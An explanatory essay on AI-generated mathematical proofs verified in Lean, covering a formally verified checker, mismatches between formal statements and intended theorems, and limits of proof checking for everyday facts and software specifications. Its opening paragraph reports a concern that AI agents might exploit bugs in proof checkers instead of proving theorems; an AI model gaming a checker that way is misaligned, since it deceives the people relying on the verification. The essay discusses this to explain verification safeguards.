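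Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had never seen an agent do this unless asked to. He responded with a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain a mistake, so Lean now includes a translation of con-leche in another programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same mistake.

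Passing so many checks makes an invalid step in the proof extremely unlikely, but the proof remains hard to understand. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide that reduces the argument to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language, without yet proving any of them in that form.

### What the statement means

A checker establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

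This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, Buzzard writes, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so. One paper claims to settle a question about commutative algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

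The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short. As Artificial Wasteland's essay *The Twenty Lines* explains clause by clause, Mathlib defines the hypothesis as the claim that every zero of zeta has a real part of ½, apart from the negative even numbers and the point s = 1. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since zeta is zero at −2.

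Experts made a mistake even here, as David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Zeta has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler's first version of the formal statement did not exclude s = 1, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is about −0.98, so the omission was harmless, but a checker alone could not have shown that.

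Longer statements are harder to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a badly wrong statement would probably be unprovable.

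### Why everyday facts have no such checker

Mathematics suits a proof checker because everything follows from a few axioms that its users have agreed on, but a person's birthday doesn't follow from any axioms. A programmer could add a database of birthdays to Lean as extra axioms, and the kernel would then verify conclusions such as who is older than whom. But if one of the dates were wrong, the kernel would also verify false conclusions drawn from it.

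Many everyday questions also lack an exact meaning. Before a checker can test whether a flat is "suitable for a family", somebody has to define "suitable". If a language model translates the question into formal rules, it can make the kind of error that the checker was supposed to prevent. Amazon's checks of chatbot answers against explicit rules can work well for something like a company's holiday policy, where the rules are already written down, but most questions do not come with such rules.

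Software lies between the two. Programmers can state exactly what some programs should do and then prove that the code does it, but few have done so because of the work involved. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, a secure core for operating systems, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. He expects LLMs to do much of that work, because once a statement is correct, the form of its proof hardly matters.

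The statement being proved still has to be right. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a checker will accept the proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. When proofs are easy to produce, the work and the risk of error therefore move from the code to the description of what it should do.

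### Is this the breakthrough?

People who expected a new kind of AI can reasonably say that it has arrived. Claude alone could have written 250,000 pages of argument, but nobody would have trusted them. Lean made the result reliable, and it is an entirely different sort of program, with no training data and no probabilities. This is the combination of neural and symbolic methods that Gary Marcus has recommended for years. It reduces errors by much more than a factor of ten, since a proof that Lean accepts contains essentially none. The method could also spread, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

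The opposite reading is that the proof checker is a tool, like a calculator, and that its success in combination with LLMs shows developers can obtain reliable reasoning without replacing the LLM. Proof checkers have existed since the 1960s and Lean since 2013, but they proved no famous open conjecture on their own. They became powerful when LLMs learned to write proofs for them. The combination would also not count under a forecast that literally requires AI "other than an LLM", because a language model still does the searching.

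LLMs also seem to be getting better at proofs without a checker. DeepMind's silver-medal system of 2024 worked in Lean. A year later, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, which human graders marked. But Buzzard reports that OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Those three are under 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but readers had not checked all the others, so the true share with errors may be higher.

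The disagreement matters most for work that nobody can formalise. If practice with checkable problems also makes models more careful about medicine, law and history, LLMs may become reliable enough without a new kind of AI. If it does not, a checker will give near-perfect results in mathematics and some software, while errors elsewhere will fall only as fast as the models improve. A proof checker cannot catch any of the wrong answers that Claude Fable 5.2 still gives in AA-Omniscience.
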